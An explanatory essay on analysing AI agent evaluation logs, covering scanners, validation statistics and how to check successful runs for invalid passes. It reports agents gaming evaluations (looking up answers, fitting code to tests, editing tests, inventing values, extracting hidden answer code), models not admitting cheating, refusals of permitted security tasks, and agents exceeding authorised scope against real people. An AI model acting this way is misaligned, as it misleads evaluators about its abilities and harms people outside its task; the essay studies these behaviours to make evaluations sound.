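In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) describe a procedure for this. Most of them work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. They use the word "scanner" for any automatic search for a feature, whether it is a few lines of code or a language model with written instructions. Their main example concerns refusals, but they also list a question that suits command-line tests, which is whether missing tools caused the failures. Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 failed runs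 and wants to answer that question.

### Defining what to look for

The first step is to decide whether the analysis is meant to check that the test is sound, by looking for missing programs that should have been on the machine, or to study recovery, by looking at what the agent did without them. Dubois and colleagues point out that environment problems may need attention first, because they can distort conclusions about the agent.

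The second step is to put the trajectories in a database, along with each run's model, scaffold, task, limits and result. In their example, Dubois and colleagues removed incomplete runs at this stage. That is risky here, since a broken environment may be why a run is incomplete. Setting those runs aside and counting them for each task is safer. A list of the programs installed in each container is also useful, because a trajectory shows only the programs the agent tried to use.

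Next, someone reads a sample of the runs. Dubois and colleagues suggest including passed and failed runs, runs that came close to a limit, and runs with tool errors. For a long run, it may be enough to read the beginning and end, or about five messages on either side of an error.

Reading trajectories shows what errors look like. In the `sudo` case, the message was `sudo: not found`, so a search for "command not found" would have missed it. Python reports a missing library as `No module named`, and a command that discards its error output may print nothing.

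The fourth step is to turn the question into signals that a scanner can detect. Dubois and colleagues suggest tool errors such as "command not found", but such an error isn't necessarily the cause of the failure. The evaluator needs to distinguish three claims.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A program was missing | An error message, or exit code 127 |
| The agent never got past the problem | No later installation, substitute or other route |
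| The missing program caused the failure | The agent passes when the program is present |

A scanner can usually establish the first claim and often the second. The third is about what would have happened on a different machine, which a trajectory can't show. In the `sudo` case, the program was missing, but the agent didn't need it.

### Text matching and model scanners

The fifth step is to build the scanner. Text matching takes almost no compute, so the evaluator can apply it to every run, and it always gives the same result. Dubois and colleagues provide a scanner that searches tool outputs for commands the shell could not find and returns their names, such as `nmap`. Because it ignores the model's messages, it doesn't count the agent's remarks about an error as further errors. It can still match error text in an old log, as LiveClawBench's keyword search can, or report a misspelt command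 as a missing program. It also doesn't show whether the agent installed the program a moment later.

Text matching works less well on what models write, because models can phrase the same thing in many ways. Dubois and colleagues first searched for refusals using "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found a few, but missed clear refusals that used other words.

A model scanner reads part or all of a trajectory and answers a written question about it. For missing programs, its labels could be "none missing", "missing but overcome", "missing and never overcome" and "other". Dubois and colleagues recommend defining each label with examples of what does and doesn't count. They also have the scanner explain its answer before giving a label and cite the relevant messages, so a person can check the answer. Their scanner sometimes carried on with the security task instead of grading the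 run, until they made its role clearer.

Definitions can also lead to good behaviour being mislabelled. After reviewing some results, Dubois and colleagues extended "indirect refusal" to cover agents that abandon a task and claim it can't be solved. Under that definition, it counts as an indirect refusal when an agent correctly reports a missing program and stops.

The two methods work well together here. A program can search all 1,000 runs for text that suggests an error, and a model can then read what happened after each match. The evaluator should also have the model read some runs without a match, since the search patterns will miss some errors.

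### Inspect Scout and Docent

AISI and the company Meridian Labs built Inspect Scout, an open-source tool for running scanners on thousands of trajectories in parallel. According to AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*, the tool's ready-made scanners detect refusals, signs that a model knows it is being tested, and attempts to use unavailable tools. Users can also write their own scanners and compare the results with human labels.

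Scout is most useful to an evaluator who already has a question, while Docent, from the research organisation Transluce, can also help the evaluator find one. *Introducing Docent* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes using it to find corrupted tasks, scaffold problems and unexpected behaviour. A user can ask why an agent fails on Terminal-Bench, and Docent searches the runs and groups them by type of failure. Users can also build judges, Transluce's name for model scanners that measure how common a behaviour is, and refine them with experts' labels.

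An open search can reveal behaviour that nobody would have thought to write a scanner for. In one run that Transluce describes, GPT-4o repeatedly failed a task and then began producing nonsense about "chestnut facts".

### Checking the scanner

In the sixth step, people label a sample of runs and the evaluator compares their labels with the scanner's. Precision is the share of flagged runs that have the feature. Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of runs with the feature that the scanner flags. Specificity is the share of runs without the feature that the scanner leaves unflagged. The F1 score combines precision and recall in one number, with a maximum of 1.

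Dubois and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.998 for their refusal scanner, but a scanner for missing programs may not do as well. Refusals are fairly easy to recognise, and a single researcher assigned the labels. The paper also names both GPT-5 and Sonnet 4 as the scanning model, so it is unclear which one produced the score. After reviewing these results, the researchers changed a definition and tested the scanner against the same labels again. They would need new labels to measure how well the revised scanner works on new runs.

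Whether a missing program blocked a run is partly a matter of judgment, so at least two people should label each run without seeing the scanner's answer. Their raw agreement can be misleading when the feature is rare. Suppose two annotators label 100 runs. Both answer "blocked" for six runs and "not blocked" for 88, and they disagree on six. They agree on 94% of the runs, but if each said "blocked" nine times, they would agree on about 84% by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

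```
kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)
      = (0.94 − 0.84) / (1 − 0.84)
      ≈ 0.63
```

A kappa of 0.63 is a much weaker result than 94%. If people disagree this often about which runs were blocked, the definition of a blocked run needs to be improved before anyone can judge the scanner fairly.

#### Correcting the count

Suppose the scanner flags 120 of the 1,000 runs as blocked by a missing program, and validation shows a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. The evaluator can estimate the true share from these figures:

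```
true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)
           = (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1)
           = 0.07 / 0.75
           ≈ 0.093
```

This gives about 93 blocked runs. The scanner flagged about 75 of them, missed 18 or 19, and wrongly flagged about 45 other runs. Its total of 120 was therefore fairly close to the estimated 93, but more than a third of its flags were wrong. An evaluator who excluded all 120 runs would discard about 45 legitimate failures.

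The corrected figure depends heavily on specificity. If the 95% comes from 100 unblocked runs, five of which the scanner wrongly flagged, the true specificity could plausibly be from 89% to 98%. The estimate would then range from about 15 to 130 blocked runs, even if the sensitivity is exactly 80%. Models also phrase things differently, so a correction measured on one model's runs may be wrong for another's.

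The choice of validation runs can introduce another error. Dubois and colleagues advise sampling from every category of scanner output, because a random sample may contain few examples of a rare label. Suppose a person reads 60 of the 120 flagged runs and finds 37 that were blocked, then reads 88 of the 880 unflagged runs and finds two. The scanner caught 37 of these 39 blocked runs, a recall of 95% before correcting for the person having read half of the flagged runs but only a tenth of the unflagged ones. Scaling each count up to its full group gives 74 caught and 20 missed, for a recall of 79%.

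### From a count to a cause

The last step is to use the results. If missing programs may have blocked 93 runs, the evaluator can install those programs and rerun the tasks.

Transluce reports a test of this kind on the InterCode benchmark. Docent found packages that the agent tried to use but that weren't installed. Adding them raised GPT-4o's solve rate from 68.6% to 78%. If none of the gain was due to chance, missing packages accounted for about 30% of the original failures. This is much stronger evidence than a count of error messages. It doesn't show whether the environment or the agent was at fault, because an agent with permission to install packages could have installed them itself.

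Counting timeouts without rerunning the tasks leaves more doubt about why scores differ. In a profile on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, Transluce describes using Docent to find out why GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 points lower than GPT-5 Codex on Terminal-Bench in the same scaffold. The newer model timed out in 49% of runs and the older one in 29%, and Transluce attributes the drop to timeouts, not performance. That is plausible, but some of the runs that timed out might have failed anyway. Speed is also part of performance if the time limit is an intended part of the test. Repeating the timed-out runs with a longer limit would show how many the agent could have completed.

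### AISI's study of 6,390 runs

AISI tested its own results in this way before the seven steps appeared. Its study, published in October 2025, covers nine models released between February 2024 and May 2025 by two unnamed developers, A and B. Each model made ten attempts at each of 71 private security tasks, for a total of 6,390 runs.

In each task, the agent had to find a hidden piece of text called a flag. It had a shell, Python, two tools for examining compiled programs and a tool for submitting flags, with no limit on attempts. A run ended when the agent submitted the right flag, filled its context window or used 2.5 million tokens. If the model wrote a message without calling a tool, the scaffold prompted it to continue.

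Nothing in the pass rates suggested a problem. Newer models solved more tasks, and the newest from each developer solved 55% of them at least once. AISI then read a sample of failed runs from ten tasks, calculated simple statistics for the trajectories, and searched some of the text with keywords and a language model.

#### A model that did not attempt the task

Counting messages revealed the most serious problem. About 30% of the runs by model B4 were around 800 messages long, and 95% of its messages in those runs were refusals. B4 usually submitted these refusals through the flag-submission tool, which it called 60,000 times in 710 runs. Someone who saw only the length of these runs might have thought B4 was still trying to solve the task.

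AISI concludes that it can't say whether B4 could solve the one-third of tasks it didn't attempt. But B4 refused in 30% of runs, which doesn't necessarily mean it refused 30% of tasks. Each task was run ten times, so if the refusals were scattered, most tasks would still have several genuine attempts. There is some sign that the refusals were concentrated on particular tasks, since on seven of ten unsolved tasks that AISI charted, B4 hardly used the shell or Python in the attempt shown.

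#### Long messages and fewer tool calls

Three other models, A1, B2 and B3, tended to write messages saying they were giving up. Their median message was nearly 1,000 characters long, compared with 100 or fewer for the other models. Their messages grew longer as a run went on, and they tended to make fewer tool calls when their messages were long. In one long message, A1 addressed its reader as "My dearest friend" and blamed its failure on missing program files. An evaluator should check whether the files were missing before concluding from such a message that the model gave up too early.

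The evidence for this pattern comes from charts of ten failed attempts per model, on tasks that none of the models solved. The scaffold may have contributed, because it replied to any message that lacked a tool call by asking the model to continue, which prompted another message. AISI suspects that these automatic replies also cluttered the context and may have lowered performance.

AISI then used GPT-4.1 to check individual messages for statements that, for example, the task could not be solved with the information provided. B1, B2 and B3 made such statements, or asked the user for help, in 20% to 60% of their messages. The newest models, A4 and B5, almost never did.

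The finding for B5 is weaker than it looks because the scanner had little text to search. More than 75% of B5's messages had no commentary, and the scanner didn't read the model's hidden reasoning. B5 also still refused some tasks. Keyword searches found a standard refusal in 10% of its trajectories and a usage-policy warning in 31%. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, a shorter account of the study, attributes these two problems to different agents, but the full study reports both for B5.

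#### What the study could not establish

AISI had no fixed procedure for reading runs. It checked the model scanner only by looking at some of its answers, so the scanner's precision and recall are unknown. Cost is one reason to scan only a small sample. Scanning 90 failed runs for one statement cost about £30, so scanning all 6,390 would have cost around £2,100 at the same rate.

AISI did not fix the problems and repeat the runs, so the study can't show how many more tasks the models would have solved. The study only partly addresses missing tools. AISI confirmed that every model could call each tool it was given, but a working shell can still lack the programs a task needs.

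### A survey with almost no failed commands

The survey by Bin and colleagues seems to suggest that missing tools are rarely a problem. Rules determine four of the survey's seven process indicators, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the model under test, judges the other three. The results below are for Terminal-Bench.

| Indicator | What it measures | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | Commands that failed with a listed error message, out of all commands | Rules | 0.0% |
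| P2 | Episodes with usable feedback in which the agent made good use of it | Model | 82.1% |
| P3 | Environment-management commands with a non-zero exit code | Rules | 12.5% |
| P4 | Episodes in which the agent lost track of the machine or task, with real consequences | Model | 14.7% |
| P5 | Tasks with a check near the end of the run | Rules | 29.5% |
| P6 | Attempted recoveries that succeeded | Model | 79.9% |
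| P7 | Commands that match patterns for risky actions | Rules | 0.5% |

Bin and colleagues reviewed some of the model's judgments by hand, but only as a qualitative check. The rules also have limits. In a task that required removing secret keys from a repository, P7 flagged 25.9% of the agent's commands even though the agent was doing what the task asked.

P1 covers missing commands, wrong paths, denied permissions and bad arguments, yet its share rounds to 0.0% on all four benchmarks in the survey. Zhao and colleagues, whose annotators read each failed run, found visible error signals in more than 70% of both passed and failed runs. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) reports an explicit failure signal after the first edit in 40 of 47 failed runs on repository tasks.

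The figures conflict partly because P1 is a share of commands, while the other two are shares of runs. If 73 of 100 runs contain one failed command each, and every run has 50 commands, errors appear in 73% of runs but about 1.5% of commands. The studies also differ in what they count. Zhao and colleagues count a check that exposes a mistake as an error signal, even if no command fails. P1 counts only failed commands with a listed message in stderr, the output stream that programs normally use for errors.

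These differences don't fully explain a result of zero. LongCLI-Bench has 21 tasks, and each run had at most 80 steps. With one command per step, a single match would have given a rate of at least about 0.06%, which rounds to 0.1%, so P1 found no matches at all. Yet the survey's notes on one of those runs describe missing test paths and shell failures, which means P1 evidently missed some errors it was meant to count.

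The way the runs were recorded may explain this. Many scaffolds combine stderr with ordinary output, and if this one did, a search of stderr alone would have found nothing. The rules would also have missed a failed command in a chain that returned exit code 0.

Other figures in the survey agree much better with the annotated studies. Bin and colleagues calculated P6 from runs in which the agent had tried to recover from a visible failure. They found at least one such attempt in 162 of 241 Terminal-Bench runs (67%) and 468 of 640 BashArena runs (73%). If the model's judgments are roughly right, most runs contained a visible error.

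Bin and colleagues call P1 a narrow signal and say that other problems appear elsewhere in the runs, so P1 can't show that programs were rarely missing. To check whether the scanner detects missing programs, an evaluator can run a nonexistent command in the same scaffold and analyse the resulting trajectory. If the count stays at zero, the scanner is not working.

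## Reading successful runs by hand

Evaluators look for what went wrong in a failed run but rarely question a successful one, even though an agent can sometimes pass without the ability being tested.

### What a pass can hide

Suppose an evaluator deletes `pdfinfo` from the PDF task to test recovery. The agent has to write the page count, 12, to a file. All five of these invented runs pass.

| What the agent did | What the pass shows |
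|---|---|
| Read the error, installed `poppler-utils` and counted the pages | It can count pages and recover from a missing program |
| Counted the pages in Python from the start | It can count pages |
| Read the error and guessed 12 without opening the PDF | It was lucky |
| Read the error and found 12 in a results file that the evaluator had left in the container | It can find files |
| Read the error and wrote 0, but the verifier checked only that the file existed | The verifier is too weak |

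The agent that used Python from the start did nothing wrong, and its pass should count toward a score for handling PDFs but not toward a recovery rate. A reader therefore has to know what the score should measure before judging any run. The agents that guessed, copied the answer or wrote 0 took shortcuts and passed without doing the work.

Evaluators often call shortcuts cheating, but their definitions vary. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluator has implemented it. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, published the paper in December 2025. The paper's *Background* section adds that only the evaluator's intent matters, not whether the model knew better. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating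 as taking a shortcut to the goal by going outside the task's scope or breaking an explicit rule.

CAISI's definition is more useful for correcting a pass rate, because copying an answer inflates the rate equally whether or not the agent knows it shouldn't. AISI's definition is more useful for judging how the agent behaved.

### Checking one run

A reader can check a pass in five steps:

1. Compare the run with the intended solution. A different route is not a fault, but the point where the two diverge is the place to look.
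2. Find the obstacle. Look for the output in which the agent first met the missing program or wrong path. If there isn't one, the pass is no evidence of recovery.
3. Trace how the agent got past it. Start from the file that the verifier checked and work backwards to the command that produced its contents.
4. Check that the task allowed those means. This requires everything the agent received, including the scaffold's own prompt.
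5. Record a verdict of valid, invalid or unclear, with the numbers of the messages that support it.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) provides material to practise on, with 21,730 runs from nine models on nine benchmarks. In one benchmark, CORE-Bench Hard, the agent has to reproduce a research paper's results by running the paper's code.

In one run, o4-mini could not get an R script to work. At message 105 it wrote that running R had "proven unreliable" and that it would extract the answers directly. One question asked for the label on a figure's axis, and the agent planned to search the code for the command that sets the label.

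The intended solution is to run the script, but the script fails and the agent never repaired it. The label in the code is probably correct, so a verifier that compares answers would accept it. But the answer doesn't show that the agent can reproduce a result, so the verdict is invalid. The evidence is in message 105.

In another run, o4-mini couldn't complete a simulation and returned what it called "the most plausible answers". Two questions each asked for the name of a model, and the agent chose between two names. If those were the only candidates, random guesses would get both right one time in four.

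DeepSeek-V3 responded to errors in a script by editing the file to add invented values. The last steps of such a run can look like a script producing an ordinary result, and only the earlier edit shows where the numbers came from, so the reader has to work backwards from the answer.

All three runs began with something that failed to execute. A broken environment can therefore produce invalid passes as well as spurious failures, so an evaluator who plants a fault to test recovery should expect some of both.

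The agent's own account is weak evidence for judging a run. AISI found that models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked, and often did not mention it in their reasoning. Commands and outputs are better evidence, but they can be incomplete. Kapoor and colleagues found that the prompt in one scaffold for TAU-bench, a customer-service benchmark, contained real examples from the benchmark. An agent can use a leaked example, or open a file whose path it remembers from training, without running a suspicious command.

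A valid verdict also doesn't mean the work is good. Kirgis and colleagues cite a METR finding that maintainers would not merge about half of the SWE-bench solutions that pass the tests.

### How common invalid passes are

Kapoor and colleagues used GPT-5 to scan 1,634 runs from three benchmarks, including AssistantBench, whose questions require searching the web. In 44.7% of the successful AssistantBench runs, GPT-5 found that the agent had not retrieved support for everything in its answer. People checked 49 of the runs it flagged and agreed with it on 87%. If GPT-5 was equally accurate on successful AssistantBench runs, about 39% of them had this problem.

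That figure isn't a rate of lucky guesses, because an answer can be mostly supported. In one example, the agent found the closest bar but claimed without checking that it had wheelchair access.

A result from CORE-Bench is more relevant to recovery. The scanner flagged environment problems that the agent could not get past, such as a dependency that wouldn't install, in 40.3% of failed runs and 10.6% of successful ones. If a flagged run succeeded, either the barrier was passable after all and the agent deserves credit for finding a way past it, or the agent found the answer without doing the work. The scanner's label doesn't show which, so these runs are worth reading.

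Kapoor and colleagues also report eight cases in which agents came across a benchmark's answer online. The three they print show why someone should read such cases before counting them as invalid passes. In one, the agent noted that the page contained the question but not the answer, and kept searching. In another, the agent found the answer "McDonald's" and set out to check it. In the third, the agent ended the run with an empty answer.

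CAISI searched its own past runs for shortcuts that had led to a pass. Model reviewers flagged the candidates, and people confirmed every successful case.

| Benchmark | Shortcut | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Looking up the answer or a walkthrough online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Reading a newer version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fitting the code to the tests | 0.2% |
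| CVE-Bench, internal version | Disabling a server without using the intended vulnerability | 4.8% |

Hamin and Edelman call these figures lower bounds because the reviewers may have missed some cases. The figures also understate the effect on a single model's score. According to CAISI, all five cases of fitting the code to the tests came from o4-mini, which attempted 498 tasks. That is 1% of its runs and a larger share of its passes (2% if it passed half the tasks). The other four models had no such cases, so comparing their scores with o4-mini's would be slightly unfair to them.

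Unsuccessful shortcuts were much more common. On Cybench, where the answer is a hidden piece of text, every model tried to guess it on at least one task, and no guess was right. On SWE-bench Verified, all five models edited the tests at least once, but the scoring system restores the tests before it grades a run. Kirgis and colleagues therefore advise comparing how often a behaviour occurs in passed and failed runs. A shortcut that appears only in failed runs is evidence of how the agent behaves, but it doesn't inflate the agent's score.

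These rates differ too much to give a general figure, so an evaluator who wants to know how many of an agent's passes are valid has to read some of them.

### Which passes to read

The most suspicious passes should be read first. Dubois and colleagues suggest reading successful runs with unusually few steps, which may indicate a shortcut, and runs in which a model solved a hard task despite failing easier ones. For command-line tasks, it also makes sense to read passes in which the agent never encountered a planted fault or never opened any of the files it should have needed.

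Such a selection helps the evaluator find defects, but it can't be used to estimate how common they are, because it usually contains a higher share of invalid runs than the rest. It also covers only the kinds of shortcut that the evaluator expected. For example, an agent can take 80 steps to find an answer file, and its run will look normal in a list of run lengths. So the evaluator also needs a random sample.

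Suppose an agent passes 60 of 100 runs. A reader picks 30 of the 60 passes at random and finds three that are invalid.

```
invalid share in the sample = 3 / 30 = 10%
estimated invalid passes    = 10% of 60 = 6
estimated valid pass rate   = (60 − 6) / 100 = 54%
```

The 95% interval for the number of invalid passes among the 60 is three to 13, so the valid pass rate could be anywhere from 47% to 57%. If another agent in the same test had a valid pass rate of 50%, the reader could not yet say which was better.

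A sample with no invalid passes also doesn't rule out invalid passes elsewhere. If 10% of an agent's passes were invalid, a reader would still find 30 valid ones in a row about 4% of the time (0.9^30 ≈ 0.042). So when none of the 30 is invalid, the 95% upper bound on the invalid share is about 10%. This bound applies to all the passes the agent would produce in many more runs. For these 60 alone, half of which the reader has already cleared, the upper bound is four invalid passes, or about 7%.

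A sample of 30 successful runs will usually miss rare shortcuts. If 1% of passes are invalid, a sample of that size will contain none of them about three times in four. A reader would need to check roughly 300 runs to have a 95% chance of finding one.

As when validating a scanner, the evaluator has to scale up the counts for suspicious and randomly chosen runs separately. Suppose ten of the 60 passes look suspicious, and a reader checks all ten and finds five invalid. The reader then checks 25 of the other 50 at random and finds one invalid, which scales to two in 50. The best estimate is therefore seven invalid passes, which leaves 53 valid passes in 100 runs, a rate of 53%. Pooling the two groups would overstate the number of invalid passes, because six in 35 scales to about ten in 60.

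A weak verifier affects every run of its task. In CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, which has 15 tasks, several models exploited the same loopholes in the same few tasks. The sample should therefore include passes from as many tasks as possible, since one run of each of 30 tasks gives much more information about a benchmark than 30 runs spread over three tasks. When a reader finds an invalid pass, the next step is to read the other passes on that task.

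### When the treatment of shortcuts decides the result

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half of the time. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same kind of scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways.

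| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Exclude | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is more than 20 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs of the same model. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

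METR normally counts cheating runs as failures, which is too harsh if the model could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Excluding them leaves no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Any cheating that METR failed to detect would inflate all three figures.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that a benchmark exists to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, so when an agent succeeds through an unforeseen shortcut, the important question is whether it would still succeed after a small change in the scaffold or environment. They are responding to the argument, which they describe as "a win is a win", that such runs should count as successes because the agent has shown a capability and evaluators shouldn't dictate its methods.

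An evaluator can test whether the agent could have succeeded without the loophole by closing it and running the task again. In the PDF task, the evaluator would delete the results file. If the agent then installs `poppler-utils` and counts the pages, it already had the ability, and marking the original run as a failure would have been wrong. If it fails, the original pass was not evidence of recovery. METR's three numbers are so far apart because evaluators can't determine this from the existing runs.

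### Resourceful repair and unauthorised action

A shortcut and a repair can involve the same command. CAISI ran SWE-bench Verified with internet access so that agents could install the packages they needed. In some runs, OpenAI's o3 used that access to get a newer version of the library it was supposed to fix, and read how someone else had fixed it. If it had used the same installer to add a missing dependency, that would have been ordinary recovery from an environment error.

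The reader therefore has to ask what the agent used the access for and whether the task allowed it. The instructions don't always make this clear. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes two faults in its own prompt for CVE-Bench. The prompt prohibited looking up more information about the vulnerability, although CAISI thought it reasonable for an agent to download the program's source code. It also didn't require the agent to use the specified vulnerability, although the test was about doing so.

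Under that prompt, an agent could break a rule and still have its pass counted as valid, or follow every rule and have its pass counted as invalid. CAISI fixed both problems and now advises evaluators to state all the rules they intend to enforce and no others. Clearer rules also reduced false alarms from its model reviewers.

A reader should record separately whether the pass shows the ability and whether the agent stayed within its authorised scope, because a run can do one without the other. For example, an agent that needs disk space to install a package might delete another user's files to get it, then do the rest of the task honestly. The run is good evidence that the agent can install software, but also that it should not be given access to a shared machine.

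The scope of a task also limits how persistent an agent should be. An agent with administrator rights in a disposable container may install programs, replace libraries and change settings there, but it may not use a password it happens to find or act on other people's machines and accounts, even if it has no other way to reach the goal. In several incidents during testing in 2026, agents went beyond their authorised scope and acted against real people or organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* counts unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs of a single evaluation.

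Ranking agents by pass rate can therefore place one that respects such a limit below one that crosses it. CAISI points out the same unfairness in comparisons between models. Evaluators can correct this by failing any run that breaks a stated rule, as CAISI tells agents to expect in its new CVE-Bench prompt.

### Costs and disagreements

Reading 30 successful runs at 20 minutes each would take ten hours, and a second reader would double that. AISI nevertheless reviews transcripts by hand for all of its published capability results. To the best of its knowledge, no model has improved its result in them by cheating, though its reviewers could only catch cheating they recognised.

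CAISI warns that spot checks may miss infrequent cheating, which is a reason to let a scanner choose some of the runs that people read. Early on, it helps if the scanner flags too much, such as every successful run that differs from the intended solution. CAISI also gives its reviewers the original score and information about the intended solution (*Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*).

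But a scanner's output doesn't show which shortcuts it missed. Kapoor and colleagues checked by hand only runs that their scanner had flagged, because false negatives are much harder to find in long transcripts, so their checks don't show how many shortcuts it missed. In this process, only reading a random sample that includes unflagged passes can reveal a kind of shortcut nobody thought to look for.

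Human readers don't always agree. Kirgis and colleagues reviewed 50 customer-service tasks from TAU-bench and judged that 25 had errors or ambiguities serious enough to make the results unreliable. They later learned that a team at Amazon had reviewed the same tasks and flagged 24. The two teams agreed on 41 of the 50, which gives a kappa of 0.64. Both teams were looking for faulty tasks rather than invalid passes, but both kinds of review require comparing a record with written rules.

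Two models did the same job less selectively. GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks, including 12 that Kirgis and colleagues considered sound, and missed two they considered faulty. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33, including nine sound ones, and missed one. The low number of misses may overstate how well the models find faulty tasks, since Kirgis and colleagues started from automated labels before checking each task themselves.

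Manual reading is therefore an imperfect standard for measuring scanners. It needs more than one reader, as does labelling runs for a scanner. Dubois and colleagues add that readers ideally shouldn't know what result the researcher expects. When the readers can't settle a case, the evaluator should report it as unclear. If two of the 30 passes in the earlier example were unclear, in addition to the three invalid ones, the valid pass rate would be 54% with the unclear passes counted as valid and 50% with them counted as invalid.

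Publishing the trajectories lets others reread them when they learn of a new shortcut. SWE-bench's maintainers publish the trajectories for runs on its leaderboard. After users discovered that agents could find future versions of the code in a repository's Git history, other people went back through the published runs to see how much the loophole had affected the rankings.
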